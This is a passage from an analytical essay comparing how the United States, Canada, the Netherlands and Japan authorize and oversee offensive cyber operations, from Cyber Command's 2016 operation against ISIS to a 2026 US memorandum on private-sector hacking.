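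Cyber Command complained about the many informal meetings and briefings it had to hold in addition to preparing the documents, and worried that it would have to repeat them for each proposed action within a mission. Repeating them would be a serious problem for an operation in which one discovery leads to the next.

### The objections inside the government

The concept of operations is dated 12 September 2016. At the end of the review by other agencies, some departments formally objected, or "non-concurred" in Cyber Command's terms. Censors redacted the number of departments that objected and most of their reasons. The command resolved some objections directly with the departments and took the rest to the Secretary of Defense. The Deputies and Principals Committees then met, and the planners changed the concept. The Secretary approved the revised version, and an order of 8 November authorized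 the operation, eight weeks after the date on the concept.

The reviews therefore changed the plan as well as delaying it. A *Wall Street Journal* article in the National Security Archive's collection quotes the assessment's finding that the time spent on the objections "prevented" Cyber Command from doing something as originally designed. Censors removed the verb that follows, so outsiders cannot judge whether the objections were worth the delay.

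### Telling the countries where the servers stood

The best-known objection came from officials at the CIA, the State Department and the FBI, who did not want Cyber Command to operate in the host countries without telling their governments. The hosting sites were in about 35 countries, many of them US allies, The Hill reported, citing a *Washington Post* article.

SC Magazine's *Pentagon removed online ISIS propaganda in secret operation Glowing Symphony* gives the main arguments for and against telling allied governments beforehand. An ally that found out later might stop cooperating in cyber investigations. But each additional government that knew of the plan made a leak more likely, and a leak could warn the group to move its files. The weight of each argument depends on the country. There seems to be little benefit in surprising a close ally whose police could have helped, while telling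 a government with poor security might have ruined the operation.

Senior officials argued about this at meetings in the White House Situation Room. The agencies agreed on a notification plan, dated 4 November, but censors redacted almost all of it. The remaining contact details show only that Israel and the Netherlands had some part in the operation.

In the end the United States notified 15 countries, and the operators acted in five or six. The compromise settled those cases, but officials still disagreed about whether the United States had to warn an ally before removing content from a server in that ally's territory. The Trump administration inherited the question, and it came up again in the 2022 revision of NSPM-13.

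The gap between 35 and five or six is puzzling. Perhaps the reviews cut the plan down, the operators could reach what they needed from fewer places, or the group moved its material. A list of notified countries is also correct only while the files stay where they are. If an administrator copied them to a server in a country that had not been notified, the operators would have had permission to act against the account, but perhaps not on the new server.

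### The first night and the results

Four teams worked at Fort Meade in Maryland, each with an operator at the keyboard, intelligence analysts and linguists. Neil thought more than 80 people were in the room. When he gave the order, the teams logged in as members of the Islamic State, took screenshots, changed passwords and deleted folders. Someone crossed each finished target off the sheet on the wall. After taking the ten nodes, the teams continued down the list for another five or six hours.

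The initial approval covered 30 days, but the operation was still running in July 2017. In the later phase, operators used slow downloads, failed logins and uploads that never arrived to try to frustrate the group's members and make them suspicious of one another.

U.S. Cyber Command's assessment framework distinguishes measures of performance, which show whether forces carried out their tasks, from measures of effectiveness, which track changes in the adversary's behavior or capabilities. The command rated its performance successful on all but two of the indicators it evaluated, and successful with caveats on those two. It also reported that the forces had acted against "only those target elements approved for action". This is the most direct public evidence that an operation of this size stayed within its target list, but it comes from the command that ran the operation, and nobody outside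 the government can check it.

The evidence on effectiveness is mixed. Three people who knew the internal reports told NPR that after six months most of the group's media servers were down and it had not managed to rebuild them. Martelle cites research showing that English-language extremist activity on Twitter fell markedly in November 2016 and did not recover in the following months. But the group was also losing territory, and Twitter may have been removing accounts. NPR also mentions the end of the magazine *Dabiq*, but its last issue came out in July 2016, before the authorization.

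Other accounts are less favorable. *U.S. Cyberweapons, Used Against Iran and North Korea, Are a Disappointment*, a *New York Times* article, reported that officials later discovered the group had restored the deleted material or moved it to other servers. In *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (2017), a copy of the *Post* article, Rita Katz, who runs a company that monitors extremists online, said that the group's main channel on the messaging app Telegram had suffered no significant disruption. Cyber Command claimed mainly that it had made the group spend time and resources, which is consistent with these accounts.

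### What the list settled and what operators decided

Before the operation's first night, officials had decided which people and accounts operators could act against and which governments to tell. They had also set a 30-day window, and planners had laid out specific techniques. Other customers' data was off limits. An operator could tell from the target list whether to delete a particular account, as long as the intelligence behind the list was right.

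It was less useful for obstacles along the way. Early in the operation, a security question on one account asked for the name of its owner's pet. Neil recalled that a failure there would have blocked the next 20 or 30 targets. An analyst at the back of the room, who had followed the owner for a year and knew that he used "1257" for everything, suggested trying it, and it worked. A wrong guess might have locked the account or alerted its owner, and the people in the room decided within moments to take that risk.

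The decision was easy to supervise, however, because the account was on the list, the analyst knew its owner's habits, and the mission's leader was present. An AI agent facing the same question would need to know whether guessing was permitted, how many attempts it could make, and whether it could look for the answer in an unapproved account.

Operators had more freedom in the later phase, when the task force watched how the group reacted and adjusted its plans. Delaying an upload and putting a false image into a video can both count as disrupting the same person's work, but they carry different risks. The interviews suggest that operators proposed ideas directly to generals, who added some to a list of options. It is unclear how often operators went back for approval before trying a variation.

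The plan also partly covered surprises. Its checklist required a report to Cyber Command every six hours, with separate arrangements for internal disagreement, a change in the mission's parameters, or a call from another part of the military to stop. These instructions cover when to speak to someone, so operators can follow them even in situations nobody foresaw.

The task force planned to recover data from the group's servers, but the command could not handle the terabytes that came in and still needed a policy for captured data. An order to delete files doesn't establish who may keep copies, or what happens to any records in them that belong to people outside the group.

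During the operation, some staff proposed giving allied partners newly found aim points, the exact places to apply an effect. C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) reports that officials had sometimes found effects easier to achieve through partners. But a US target list does not bind another country's operators. In a review on 22 November, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) asked whether the partners' own deconfliction would be enough, and recommended a written agreement with them before sharing the aim points.

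The same review found the command's deconfliction procedures too immature and called for an approved target list that reflected the results of deconfliction. It also found that on 9 November, the day after the authorization, the operations center updated the mission checklist to version 14 while the people carrying out the mission still had version 13. The released slides do not show what had changed. If the new version had withdrawn a permission, a team using the old one could have violated the order without knowing it.

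## Statutory authorizations in Canada and the Netherlands

Outsiders have learned about the American rules largely from a leak, censored files and officials' remarks. Canada and the Netherlands have put their main rules in public statutes, and outside bodies review how the agencies apply them. The individual authorizations stay secret, but Canada's reviewers have read some of them and published part of what they found.

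### The Canadian act

Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), could not run cyber operations on its own authority until August 2019, when the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) took effect. Parliament had not amended the act by June 2026.

The act provides for active and defensive cyber operations. Active operations degrade, disrupt, influence or interfere with the capabilities, intentions or activities of a foreign person, state, organization or terrorist group, as they relate to international affairs, defence or security. Defensive operations help protect the federal government's systems and any others that the Minister of National Defence designates as important to it. The designated systems include those of the governments of Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine, according to CSE's *Communications Security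 Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026*. A Canadian defensive operation could therefore disrupt a server in a third country to protect a ministry in Kyiv.

CSE needs an authorization from the Minister of National Defence for both active and defensive cyber operations. For an active operation, the Minister of Foreign Affairs must also have requested or consented to the authorization. For a defensive one, the defence minister only has to consult the foreign minister. CSE calls this a "two-key" system, which is accurate for active operations but overstates the foreign minister's role in defensive ones, since the defence minister can go ahead over the foreign minister's objection. The defence minister must exercise the power personally, whereas the US President delegated his under NSPM-13.

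The head of CSE applies in writing and sets out the facts. The minister may then issue an authorization only on reasonable grounds to believe that:

- every activity it would permit is reasonable and proportionate, given the objective and the nature of the activities
- CSE could not reasonably achieve the objective by other means
- CSE will acquire no information except under a separate authorization for intelligence or cybersecurity.

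"Proportionate" has a wider meaning here than in the law of armed conflict. The minister compares the activities with the objective, and the act doesn't single out civilian harm or any other adverse effect. An authorization lasts at most a year. The minister can extend authorizations for intelligence and cybersecurity, but CSE has to apply again for cyber operations.

Each authorization must specify the activities "or classes of activities" that it permits. These can include gaining access to systems, installing, modifying, disrupting or deleting anything on them, doing whatever is reasonably necessary to keep the operation covert, and any other reasonable activity that is "reasonably necessary in aid of" an authorized one. The last category matters most for the intrusion path. If State A in the invented example were operating under the Canadian act, taking over the household router in country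 B would probably count as an aid to disabling the command server in country C. Canadian law would not require the consent of the router's owner or country B, because an authorization applies despite the laws of any foreign state.

### What no minister can authorize

In any active or defensive operation, the act prohibits CSE from causing death or bodily harm, intentionally or by criminal negligence, and from wilfully attempting to obstruct, pervert or defeat the course of justice or democracy. The minister has no power to make exceptions. Under PPD-20, an operation likely to cause death went to the President for a decision. The Canadian act prohibits such an operation, at least if CSE intends the death or is reckless about it.

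That condition about CSE's state of mind makes the first prohibition narrower than it sounds. Criminal negligence in Canadian law means wanton or reckless disregard for other people's lives or safety. If shutting down the command server took the clinic offline and a patient died, CSE would have broken the prohibition if its operators had seen the clinic on the customer list and carried on without checking, but probably not if they had looked carefully and found nothing. The prohibition does not cover financial loss, so an outage that ruined several of the 40 other customers would count only in the minister's judgment of what is proportionate.

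The term "democracy" is more open to interpretation. The act doesn't limit it to Canadian democracy, so it seems to prohibit rigging a foreign vote, but an operator could reasonably wonder whether it also prohibits silencing a state broadcaster a week before an election.

CSE also may not direct an operation at a Canadian or anyone in Canada, or at any part of the global information infrastructure that is in Canada. "Canadian" includes companies incorporated in Canada. The act doesn't define "directed at", so if the hosting company in country C turned out to be Canadian, operators would have to decide whether passing through its administration console was directed at the company or only at the server behind it.

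All of this applies to operations under CSE's own authorizations. When CSE assists the armed forces with their operations, it has the same legal powers and limits as they do, and the wording of the two prohibitions does not cover that assistance.

### When a fact changes

Unlike PPD-20, the act sets out what happens if a fact in the application changes significantly. The head of CSE must notify the minister as soon as feasible. If the minister agrees that the change is significant, the minister must tell the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body that reviews Canada's security agencies. The minister can also amend or repeal the authorization.

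However, the act doesn't require operators to stop while they wait. The duty to report changes also depends on how detailed the application was. A move to another provider would be a changed fact if CSE had named the hosting company and country C, but not if it had written only that hostile services rent servers abroad. A vague application therefore permits more and requires CSE to report less.

### What the reviewers found

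An Intelligence Commissioner must approve CSE's authorizations for intelligence and cybersecurity before they take effect, but has no role in authorizing cyber operations. Outside review of cyber operations comes afterwards, mainly from NSIRA.

NSIRA's first review covered the earliest authorizations, which ran until August 2020, though paNOW's *Spy watchdog warns of ‘significant legal risks’ if cyberops breach international law* (2024) was still reporting it as new in April 2024. NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* calls the classes of activity "highly generalized". One class was interfering with elements of the global information infrastructure, a term that covers practically every computer, network and piece of data, so almost anything CSE might do online would fit. The authorizations typically identified the target as a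 "foreign actor", and neither authorization was specific to one operation.

The applications were more informative, listing techniques and examples of what CSE had in mind. But CSE described those lists as non-exhaustive, and only the authorization has legal force, so the examples helped persuade the ministers but did not limit the operators. In early discussions, officials had said that one activity "raises difficult questions", but it was later included in a broader class with no mention of their doubts. The foreign minister had been reassured that the classes were "carefully defined".

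NSIRA recommended that CSE define the classes, techniques and intended targets more precisely in both the applications and the authorizations. CSE defended its approach, saying it "enables flexibility to maximize opportunities", with caveats to limit the risks. CSE usually obtained broad approval from the minister and then applied tighter internal controls.

Those internal controls narrow a broad authorization considerably. CSE writes a plan for each operation, a committee of directors or their superiors approves it, and the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, assesses the foreign policy risk within five business days. That assessment is advisory and does not count as approval. Some details of the target appeared only in a later document, which a director signs, though CSE said it might let a manager sign it. The minister cannot delegate the power to authorize, but a broad authorization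 still leaves the choice of target and method to officials several levels down.

NSIRA was also unsure how well operators knew the limits. In a tabletop exercise, staff were uneasy about relying on several authorizations as a mission developed, since they would need to know at each step which one they were acting under. The reviewers worried that employees who worked mainly from one operational document might not know the wider restrictions. They found a similar gap in how information was shared during operations, where CSE expected Global Affairs to report changes in foreign policy risk but had given less thought to telling Global Affairs what CSE's own operators discovered.

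In its published reply, *Communications Security Establishment's Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*, CSE agreed to be more precise but insisted that the minister had always received enough information, some of it in briefings. It also agreed to exchange new information with Global Affairs during operations. Both departments refused to draw a clearer line between active operations and "pre-emptive" defensive ones, saying the act does not provide for pre-emptive defensive operations. They explained that a defensive operation requires a credible threat to a protected system, though the threat need not have entered the system yet. CSE still judges how credible the threat is, and that judgment determines whether the foreign minister can block the operation.

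### The second review and the refusal

NSIRA next examined the operations themselves, including four in depth, in its *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)’s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*. NSIRA found that the operations were lawful but that the applications still lacked information the minister needed for a fully informed decision.

The finding of lawfulness is reassuring about the prohibitions and the treatment of Canadians. It is much weaker evidence that operators stayed within the scope the ministers intended, because the authorized class is broad enough to include almost any operation.

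This time NSIRA asked CSE to abandon "generic" applications and submit one for each operation. CSE and Global Affairs disagreed. They said that these authorizations had specific objectives against well-defined threats, and that they had added detail to the applications in 2021 and 2022. They also said that the scope had to remain wide enough for cases where the adversary's identity, the location or the context "is unknown at the time of application".

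Their argument has merit, because a ransomware group may change its servers faster than two ministers can sign a document. But it only supports leaving the server, and perhaps the country, unspecified. It doesn't explain why the minister could not specify which effects are allowed or what kinds of third-party system are off limits, since CSE knows those things, or can decide them, before it has found a target.

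In the year to March 2026, CSE had three authorizations for active operations and one for defensive operations, each of which could cover several operations. In one active operation that year, it disabled a ransomware group's infrastructure and deleted a large amount of stolen data that the group was offering for sale.

CSE also does most of its exploring before an operation, which is its answer to the worry about unknown paths. One of its officials told Parliament that intelligence work must first establish what foreign infrastructure "is connected to" and what "residual impacts" an operation might have, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. That work proceeds under the intelligence authorizations, which the Commissioner does approve. This helps if the network stays as the analysts found it. However, the Commissioner's independent approval covers only this reconnaissance, not the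 disruptive operation that follows.

### The Dutch hacking power

The Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, may both hack under the Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017. The act governs intelligence collection and gives the armed forces no power to disrupt an enemy's systems, so it is comparable to Canada's law on cyber operations only in permitting access to systems.

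Article 45 of the act distinguishes between exploring a computer, which means determining its technical features from outside, and entering it. The services may enter a computer through a third party's computer, such as the household router or the hosting company's console in the invented example.

Before they enter a system, the Dutch services need permission from the responsible minister and then approval from the TIB, a small independent committee whose decision is binding, according to the government's reply to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament. A separate supervisor, the CTIVD, checks during and after the operation whether the services follow the rules. Dutch law treats entering the router as an intrusion that needs prior approval, whereas PPD-20 left unclear whether it counted as "simple transit" or a cyber effect.

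The Dutch system requires a great deal of paperwork. The TIB reviewed 4,445 requests in 2024 and 4,615 in 2025, or more than 12 a day. These requests cover all the powers that need its review, including hacking. Canada's nearest equivalent is the foreign intelligence authorization, and CSE had three of these in the year to March 2026.

### Adding a system when the target moves

Prior review works badly if the target has left the approved server by the time the approval arrives. The government proposed a temporary act to deal with this and other bottlenecks. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, found that the government had explained the need for the act convincingly but wanted more safeguards, according to its advice published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The act took effect on 1 July 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties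 en van Defensie*, 2025). Its hacking provisions apply to investigations of countries with an offensive cyber program against the Netherlands or its interests. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, the explanatory memorandum, names Russia as a leading example.

In the bill as the Tweede Kamer received it, permission to enter one computer also covers another if three things are true:

1. The same person or organization is using it.
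2. It replaces or supplements the computer for which the service originally had permission.
3. The original permission has not expired.

The services call this *bijschrijven*, or adding a system to an existing permission. They need no new decision from the minister or the TIB to do this. A later Tweede Kamer paper calls it a "clarification" of the option to add, so the government evidently saw it as removing a doubt about the 2017 act more than creating a new power.

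The expiry date is a pure rule, and the other two conditions come fairly close, since the service can point to evidence for each. "Supplements" is the loosest word, because an organization's second mail server supplements the first, and so, in a sense, does every other machine it owns. The condition about use also covers more than ownership. State hackers often relay their traffic through strangers' hijacked routers. The hackers are arguably using such a router, so a service could add it without anyone outside the service having considered the family that owns it.

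### Supervision during the operation

The temporary act moved part of the checking from before the operation to during it. In a version of the text on the Wetgevingskalender, the government's legislative calendar, the head of the service can approve exploring a computer without a decision by the minister. The CTIVD can assess this exploration while it is under way, according to a copy of the government's reply on the parliamentary papers site 1848. The CTIVD also gained the power to make binding decisions. When the TIB approves an entry, it can alert the CTIVD to points worth watching.

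The bill also removed the requirement for a hacking request to describe the technical risks, such as the chance that an old router crashes. This change has a practical justification, because the service often can't tell what might break until it has seen the machine. But those risks fall largely on third parties, and a supervisor who steps in during the operation may be too late to prevent the crash. The supervisor also has to know where to look, and although the bill required the service to notify the CTIVD immediately about exploring, the notice contained only a reference number and a date.

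Members of the GroenLinks-PvdA party in the upper house complained that two sets of rules and two supervisors made the system complex. After the ministers reported in December 2025 on the act's first period, members of the VVD party welcomed the ability to add systems. In questions published by the Tweede Kamer, D66 members asked what the minister's optimism was based on, given that the TIB and the CTIVD had both said they could not give a full picture of the results.

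### A wide class or a way to add

Canada authorizes a class broad enough that it probably already includes an unforeseen path, while the Netherlands authorizes particular systems and lets the service extend the permission to other systems that have a stated connection with them. The table applies the two approaches to discoveries that State A's operators might make partway through an operation. The Dutch column covers only entry to collect information and follows the wording of the bill.

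| Discovery | Canadian cyber operation | Dutch temporary act |
|---|---|---|
| The household has replaced its router | Probably covered, as reasonably necessary in aid of the operation | Apparently needs new permission, because the target doesn't use the router |
| The hostile service has moved to a server at another company | Covered if the class includes such servers; CSE may have to notify the minister | Covered until the permission expires |
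| The hostile service relays its traffic through a stranger's router | Probably covered | Arguably covered, since the target is using the router |
| A clinic shares the target's machine | Still covered, but reckless or intended bodily harm is prohibited | The conditions for adding a system do not address it |

The first row shows where the Dutch approach is weakest. Authorization follows the target well, but it doesn't cover a replacement router on the route to it, because the router's only connection with the target is that the operators found it useful. Dutch operators have to request new authorization and might lose their access while they wait, whereas Canadian operators could continue.

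In return, the Dutch approach lets the CTIVD check whether evidence supports the service's account of who was using an added computer and which approved computer it replaced. When an authorization covers a class like "interfering with elements of the global information infrastructure", NSIRA can check whether CSE followed its own plan and avoided the prohibited harms, but it can't say much about whether the ministers would have approved of a particular machine. If an agent picks its own route, the Dutch approach would at least leave a record of why the agent thought each added system was allowed.

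The Dutch conditions would need to be stricter for operations that cause effects. If a service adds the wrong server and reads it, strangers lose some privacy and the service can delete what it copied, but if it wipes the server, the owner may never recover the data. A state could allow operators to add a system for passage or reading on the Dutch conditions, and require a fresh decision before they disrupt it. Canada already has separate authorizations for collecting and disrupting, so the main change there would be to require the authorization for disrupting to name its targets.

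### Japan's 2025 law

Japan's parliament passed legislation in May 2025 that lets the police, and in serious cases the Self-Defense Forces, enter servers used in cyberattacks and neutralize them, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from a new independent commission, and must consult the foreign minister before acting on a machine overseas. An outside body must therefore normally approve the disruption itself, which Canada does not require and the Dutch act does not cover. If there is no time to ask, the police or the forces may act first and notify the commission afterwards. An attack in progress nearly always seems urgent to those watching it, so the strength of the Japanese check will depend on how often the police and the forces use that exception.

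## The August 2026 US memorandum on private companies

On 12 August 2026 President Trump told the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to bring private American companies into cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Japan gave similar work, neutralizing foreign servers, to its police and armed forces. The White House published the memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), except for a classified annex, so outsiders can check its wording, which they still cannot do for NSPM-13.

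The administration argues that criminals abroad operate at a scale the government cannot match alone. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), puts American consumers' reported losses to cyber-enabled crime in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion. In it, the White House blames outdated frameworks and gaps in coordination for letting the criminal groups thrive.

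### From a proposal to written approval

The program belongs to the National Coordination Center, part of a law-enforcement network called the Homeland Security Task Force. The memorandum leaves the detailed workflow to operating procedures, but its clauses imply roughly this sequence:

1. A company passes vetting of its technical skill, staff and facilities, and signs a contract with Justice or Homeland Security.
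2. It collects leads. Other businesses may pass it threat information from their normal work, and government agencies at any level may tell it which groups threaten them. The company must disclose these agreements to the center.
3. It proposes an operation to the center as a "package", using standard templates for identifying targets.
4. Law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the Departments of State, the Treasury, Defense and Justice check the proposal for conflicts with their own work. Justice also reviews whether the operation needs a court order or other authorization.
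5. Two executive directors, one chosen by the Attorney General and the other by the Secretary of Homeland Security, review the package. The company may act only after it has written approval and direction.

The memorandum is unclear on whether an operation needs one director's approval or both. Each director may approve operations by personnel of his or her own department "after coordination" with the other, which suggests that one approval is enough. But under a later clause, "the Program Executive Directors" review every package and approve it in writing, which seems to require both. Coordination doesn't necessarily mean agreement, so the procedures would have to settle what happens when one director objects.

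The phrase about departmental personnel also raises doubt about who will carry out the operations. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) takes it to suggest that officials will, while companies develop tools and propose targets. But most of the memorandum suggests that companies will carry out the operations themselves. It defines participating companies as firms that the government will authorize "to conduct cyber operations", and it makes the company responsible for stopping an operation that goes wrong.

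The choice of law-enforcement agencies has a legal purpose. The memorandum describes the program in nearly the words of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption for police and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects a company working for such an agency. The President cannot settle that question himself. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, stressed that the memorandum creates no new authorities and cannot override a statute.

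### What the drafters kept from 2012

Much of the vocabulary comes from PPD-20, whose cyber collection is now called cyber surveillance.

| Subject | PPD-20 (2012) | Memorandum of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Entry without permission, mainly for intelligence, while trying to stay undetected | Nearly the same |
| Side effects of collecting | Part of collection if "essential and inherent" to enabling it | The same phrase, with an example: manipulation or temporary disruption not intended to cause physical effects or impair use |
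| Causing effects | Operations intended to cause or enable manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction | Activity that results in any of these five |
| Purpose | Separate offensive and defensive categories | One category |
| Gravest consequences | Death; significant property damage or retaliation; serious harm to foreign policy or the economy | Death or serious injury; use of force or armed attack |
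| Who may approve those | The President | Not the two directors; the text names nobody else |
| Other countries' consent | Required where the United States expects effects, with exceptions | No rule in the public text |
| Simple transit through networks | Outside the directive | Not mentioned |

The example in the second row partly settles an old question about how much damage an operation can do and still count as spying. Mayer Brown reads the example as a condition, so that disruption counts as surveillance only if nobody intended to impair the system's use. On that reading, switching off a service to force its users onto another one would no longer qualify. But the text introduces the example with "such as", so a lawyer could argue that other actions may also be "essential and inherent".

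The category also matters less than it did in 2012, because the two directors must approve both kinds of package. A company would still have to choose the correct category, because permission to read a server doesn't include permission to wipe it.

The change from intended to actual effects makes the definition stricter for operators. If a team only wants to read files but its tool crashes the machine, the activity has resulted in disruption and fits the definition of an effects operation. The team can learn only after the crash that it has carried out an effects operation nobody approved.

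### The bar on Critical Outcomes

The directors may not approve an operation that results in a "Critical Outcome". The term covers actions likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

Mayer Brown calls this the memorandum's one hard boundary, but Cooper and Chertoff note that the text doesn't establish whether somebody else could approve such an operation. Their reading seems right, since the clause limits only the power that the President delegates to the two directors. He may have kept the rest for himself, or the annex may deal with it.

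The definition of a Critical Outcome covers far fewer harms than PPD-20's "significant consequences". Suppose a company disables a criminal group's server and ruins 40 small businesses that share the machine. In 2012, property damage or diplomatic trouble could have sent this case to the President, but neither would by itself make it a Critical Outcome. Physical damage to equipment might still count as a use of force, but lost business and deleted data probably would not.

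"Likely" also leaves room for considerable risk. If analysts put the chance of a patient's death at one in ten, few people would call that death likely, so the directors could approve the operation without breaking the rule. The public text has no proportionality test requiring them to weigh a small chance of death against what the operation would achieve, although its general commitment to international obligations may require one where the law of armed conflict applies.

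### Criminal groups with ties to a state

A target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, a US person or US interests. The group must not be "an institutional part" of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under such a government's direction. Officials are to assume that neither is the case unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

In the invented example, a military intelligence service rents the command server, so the program could not target it if officials had clear intelligence of the rental. If a ransomware gang rented the server instead, and the same service paid the gang for half of its break-ins, the gang would remain a permissible target even if everyone knew about the payments, because it would not be wholly under the service's direction. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, a commentary by two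 researchers at the Washington institute, describes state-associated groups as expressly off limits, but the memorandum's wording excludes only groups with the closest ties to a state.

CSIS argues more persuasively that the distinction is hard to draw. Some Russian groups take money or orders from the state, others work under coercion, and Chinese state hackers commit crimes on the side. Sorting this out could take months of intelligence work, and the opportunity may be gone by then. The presumption lets the directors act without that wait, but it will sometimes send an American company into a foreign government's operation. Cooper and Chertoff suspect that this is partly the aim, because governments use criminal proxies whose links to them are hard to prove.

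A company working from its customers' reports may see an ordinary gang, while an NSA analyst has a file that connects the gang to a ministry. The review by other agencies is the main chance to combine this information before approval. The text refers to intelligence that "exists", without specifying whether it must have reached the directors.

The harder case arises after approval, when an operator inside the gang's server might find a folder of orders from a military address. The folder would be a clue but hardly clear intelligence, since criminals forge such evidence. The presumption would still hold, and no clause expressly requires the company to pause for a check. The procedures must ensure that operations target only criminal groups of the permitted kind, so they could require such a pause.

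### The duty to stop, minimize and notify

Unlike PPD-20, the 2026 memorandum sets out what operators must do when an operation exceeds its limits. If a company discovers that its activity has gone beyond the approved operation's parameters and restrictions, it must stop the operation, conduct "minimization procedures", and immediately notify the center, which notifies the Justice Department. These are definite acts, and an operator can comply without weighing anything once the discovery is clear.

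The clause gives as examples the unintentional targeting of a US person, an information system in the United States, or a system under a US person's control. Because the words "such as" introduce these examples, the duty also covers other excesses, but only where the approval sets a limit that the company can exceed. If the package permits "infrastructure used by the group" in three countries, an operator who enters a system in a fourth has plainly gone too far, but one who enters a stranger's machine in one of the three may not have.

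The memorandum doesn't define minimization, which in US surveillance law means limiting what the government keeps and passes on about Americans whose communications it collects. Such limits protect people's information, but they wouldn't restart a crashed server or remove a tool left on one. The clause also doesn't say who may let the operation resume. Cooper and Chertoff find it unclear what the Justice Department would do with the notice or what remedies the affected Americans would have.

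A separate clause on danger to life requires a company to notify the center immediately if it comes to believe, on reasonable grounds, that an approved operation "may" result in Critical Outcomes. This threshold is lower than the one for the bar on approval, which applies only if such an outcome is likely. But the clause does not require the company to stop. Read literally, the memorandum requires an operator to cease on finding an American's laptop on the path, but only to report on finding that an outage might kill a foreign patient. Arguably, the directors had no power to approve a lethal operation, so continuing would exceed the approval and trigger the duty to cease. That argument works if death has become likely, but is less convincing if it is merely possible. One sentence in the procedures could settle whether the company must stop.

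### Systems that belong to foreigners

In the invented example, the household router in country B belongs to a foreign family and is located abroad, so none of the listed examples applies to it. The company has to stop only if its package excluded the router, for instance by listing every system the company could enter. If the package describes the target and lets the company choose the path, the company can take over the router without exceeding the package.

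Even a similar router in an American's holiday home in B might not trigger the duty, because the examples refer to "targeting", and operators who pass through a router are aiming at something else. But if an American company controls the administration console in country C and the operators change its settings, they have at least some reason to treat the change as targeting a US person's system. Two consoles with the same function and customers could therefore get different protection because of who owns them.

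Other parts of the memorandum could give foreigners some protection. The center must respect US international obligations, the State Department takes part in the checks before approval, and the Justice Department must ensure that activity implicating those obligations receives any necessary authorization. How much this helps country B depends on the American view of sovereignty and on whether anyone knew about the router when the agencies reviewed the plan. Mayer Brown expects officials to write nonpublic procedures on foreign sovereignty. The family could not enforce any of these protections, because the memorandum disclaims any rights for any party against the United States.

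### The bond and the risk to companies

The family might sue the company, perhaps in the family's own country. Bailey said the US government cannot protect contractors from foreign civil and criminal law, so "they're buying a lot of risk without much protection." *License to Hack* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also finds no shield from civil liability for collateral damage.

Under US law, a company's protection depends on the limits of its authorization. Cooper and Chertoff cite a recent Supreme Court decision, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, under which contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct that the government did not specifically order or authorize. Bailey thinks companies will be protected only if they follow directions and exercise no discretion, but a company that chooses its own route into a network exercises a good deal of discretion.

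The departments may also require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it fails to comply with its contract. The minimum would matter to a small specialist firm but hardly at all to a large defense contractor, though the departments can set a higher amount. The memorandum does not direct the forfeited money to people whose systems the company damaged.

These penalties may discourage companies from reporting excesses. The duty to stop begins when the company "discovers" an excess, and reporting one may amount to admitting a breach that costs the company its bond. The company therefore has some reason not to look closely at whose machine it has entered. It also has reason to propose vague packages, since broad parameters are hard to exceed. The directors can refuse such packages, or write contracts that treat prompt reporting leniently. Annual evaluations of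 each company might also help, if the center can compare the company's reports with independent records of what it did.

### Supporters and critics

The best argument for the program is that existing methods, such as going to court, are slow. The law firm Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* describes a 2020 case in which a Virginia court allowed a technology company to act against TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals could use for attacks. The company's action and Cyber Command's efforts together eliminated 94 percent of TrickBot's servers. Steptoe doubts that courts can approve such operations fast enough or have the technical knowledge to judge them, and thinks the new program would be faster while keeping government oversight.

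Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology doubts that it can. Companies with more freedom are more likely to disturb a government operation, for example by alerting suspects just before the Justice Department indicts them. Checks between agencies reduce that danger, but they use up the time the companies were supposed to save. PPD-20 drew the same complaint for years. More contractors could still increase the number of operations, even if each took as long as before, provided the agencies could review them all. Leiserson had not seen a budget large enough for that, and the memorandum provides no money.

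CSIS supports the idea with conditions. It wants the government to give companies a list of permitted targets and the intelligence behind it, and Congress to grant blanket legal protection for the first year. It also wants the program to begin with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. Critics consider attribution the plan's weak point, and a list would relieve companies of much of that work. Jason Kikta of the software company Automox called it "farcical" to think that private firms could attribute attacks better than the NSA. Firms sometimes see attacks on their customers before any agency does, but they must still work out who ordered them.

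Analysts also disagree about whom the program would target. Bailey notes that the memorandum sets no clear limits on "crimes". He cannot rule out surveillance of foreign groups that try to influence American politics, though he hopes existing law would forbid it. CSIS expects the administration to include Mexican cartels, which might retaliate against a company's employees. Bailey predicts in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (2026) that executives of companies large enough to matter won't accept such poorly defined risks.

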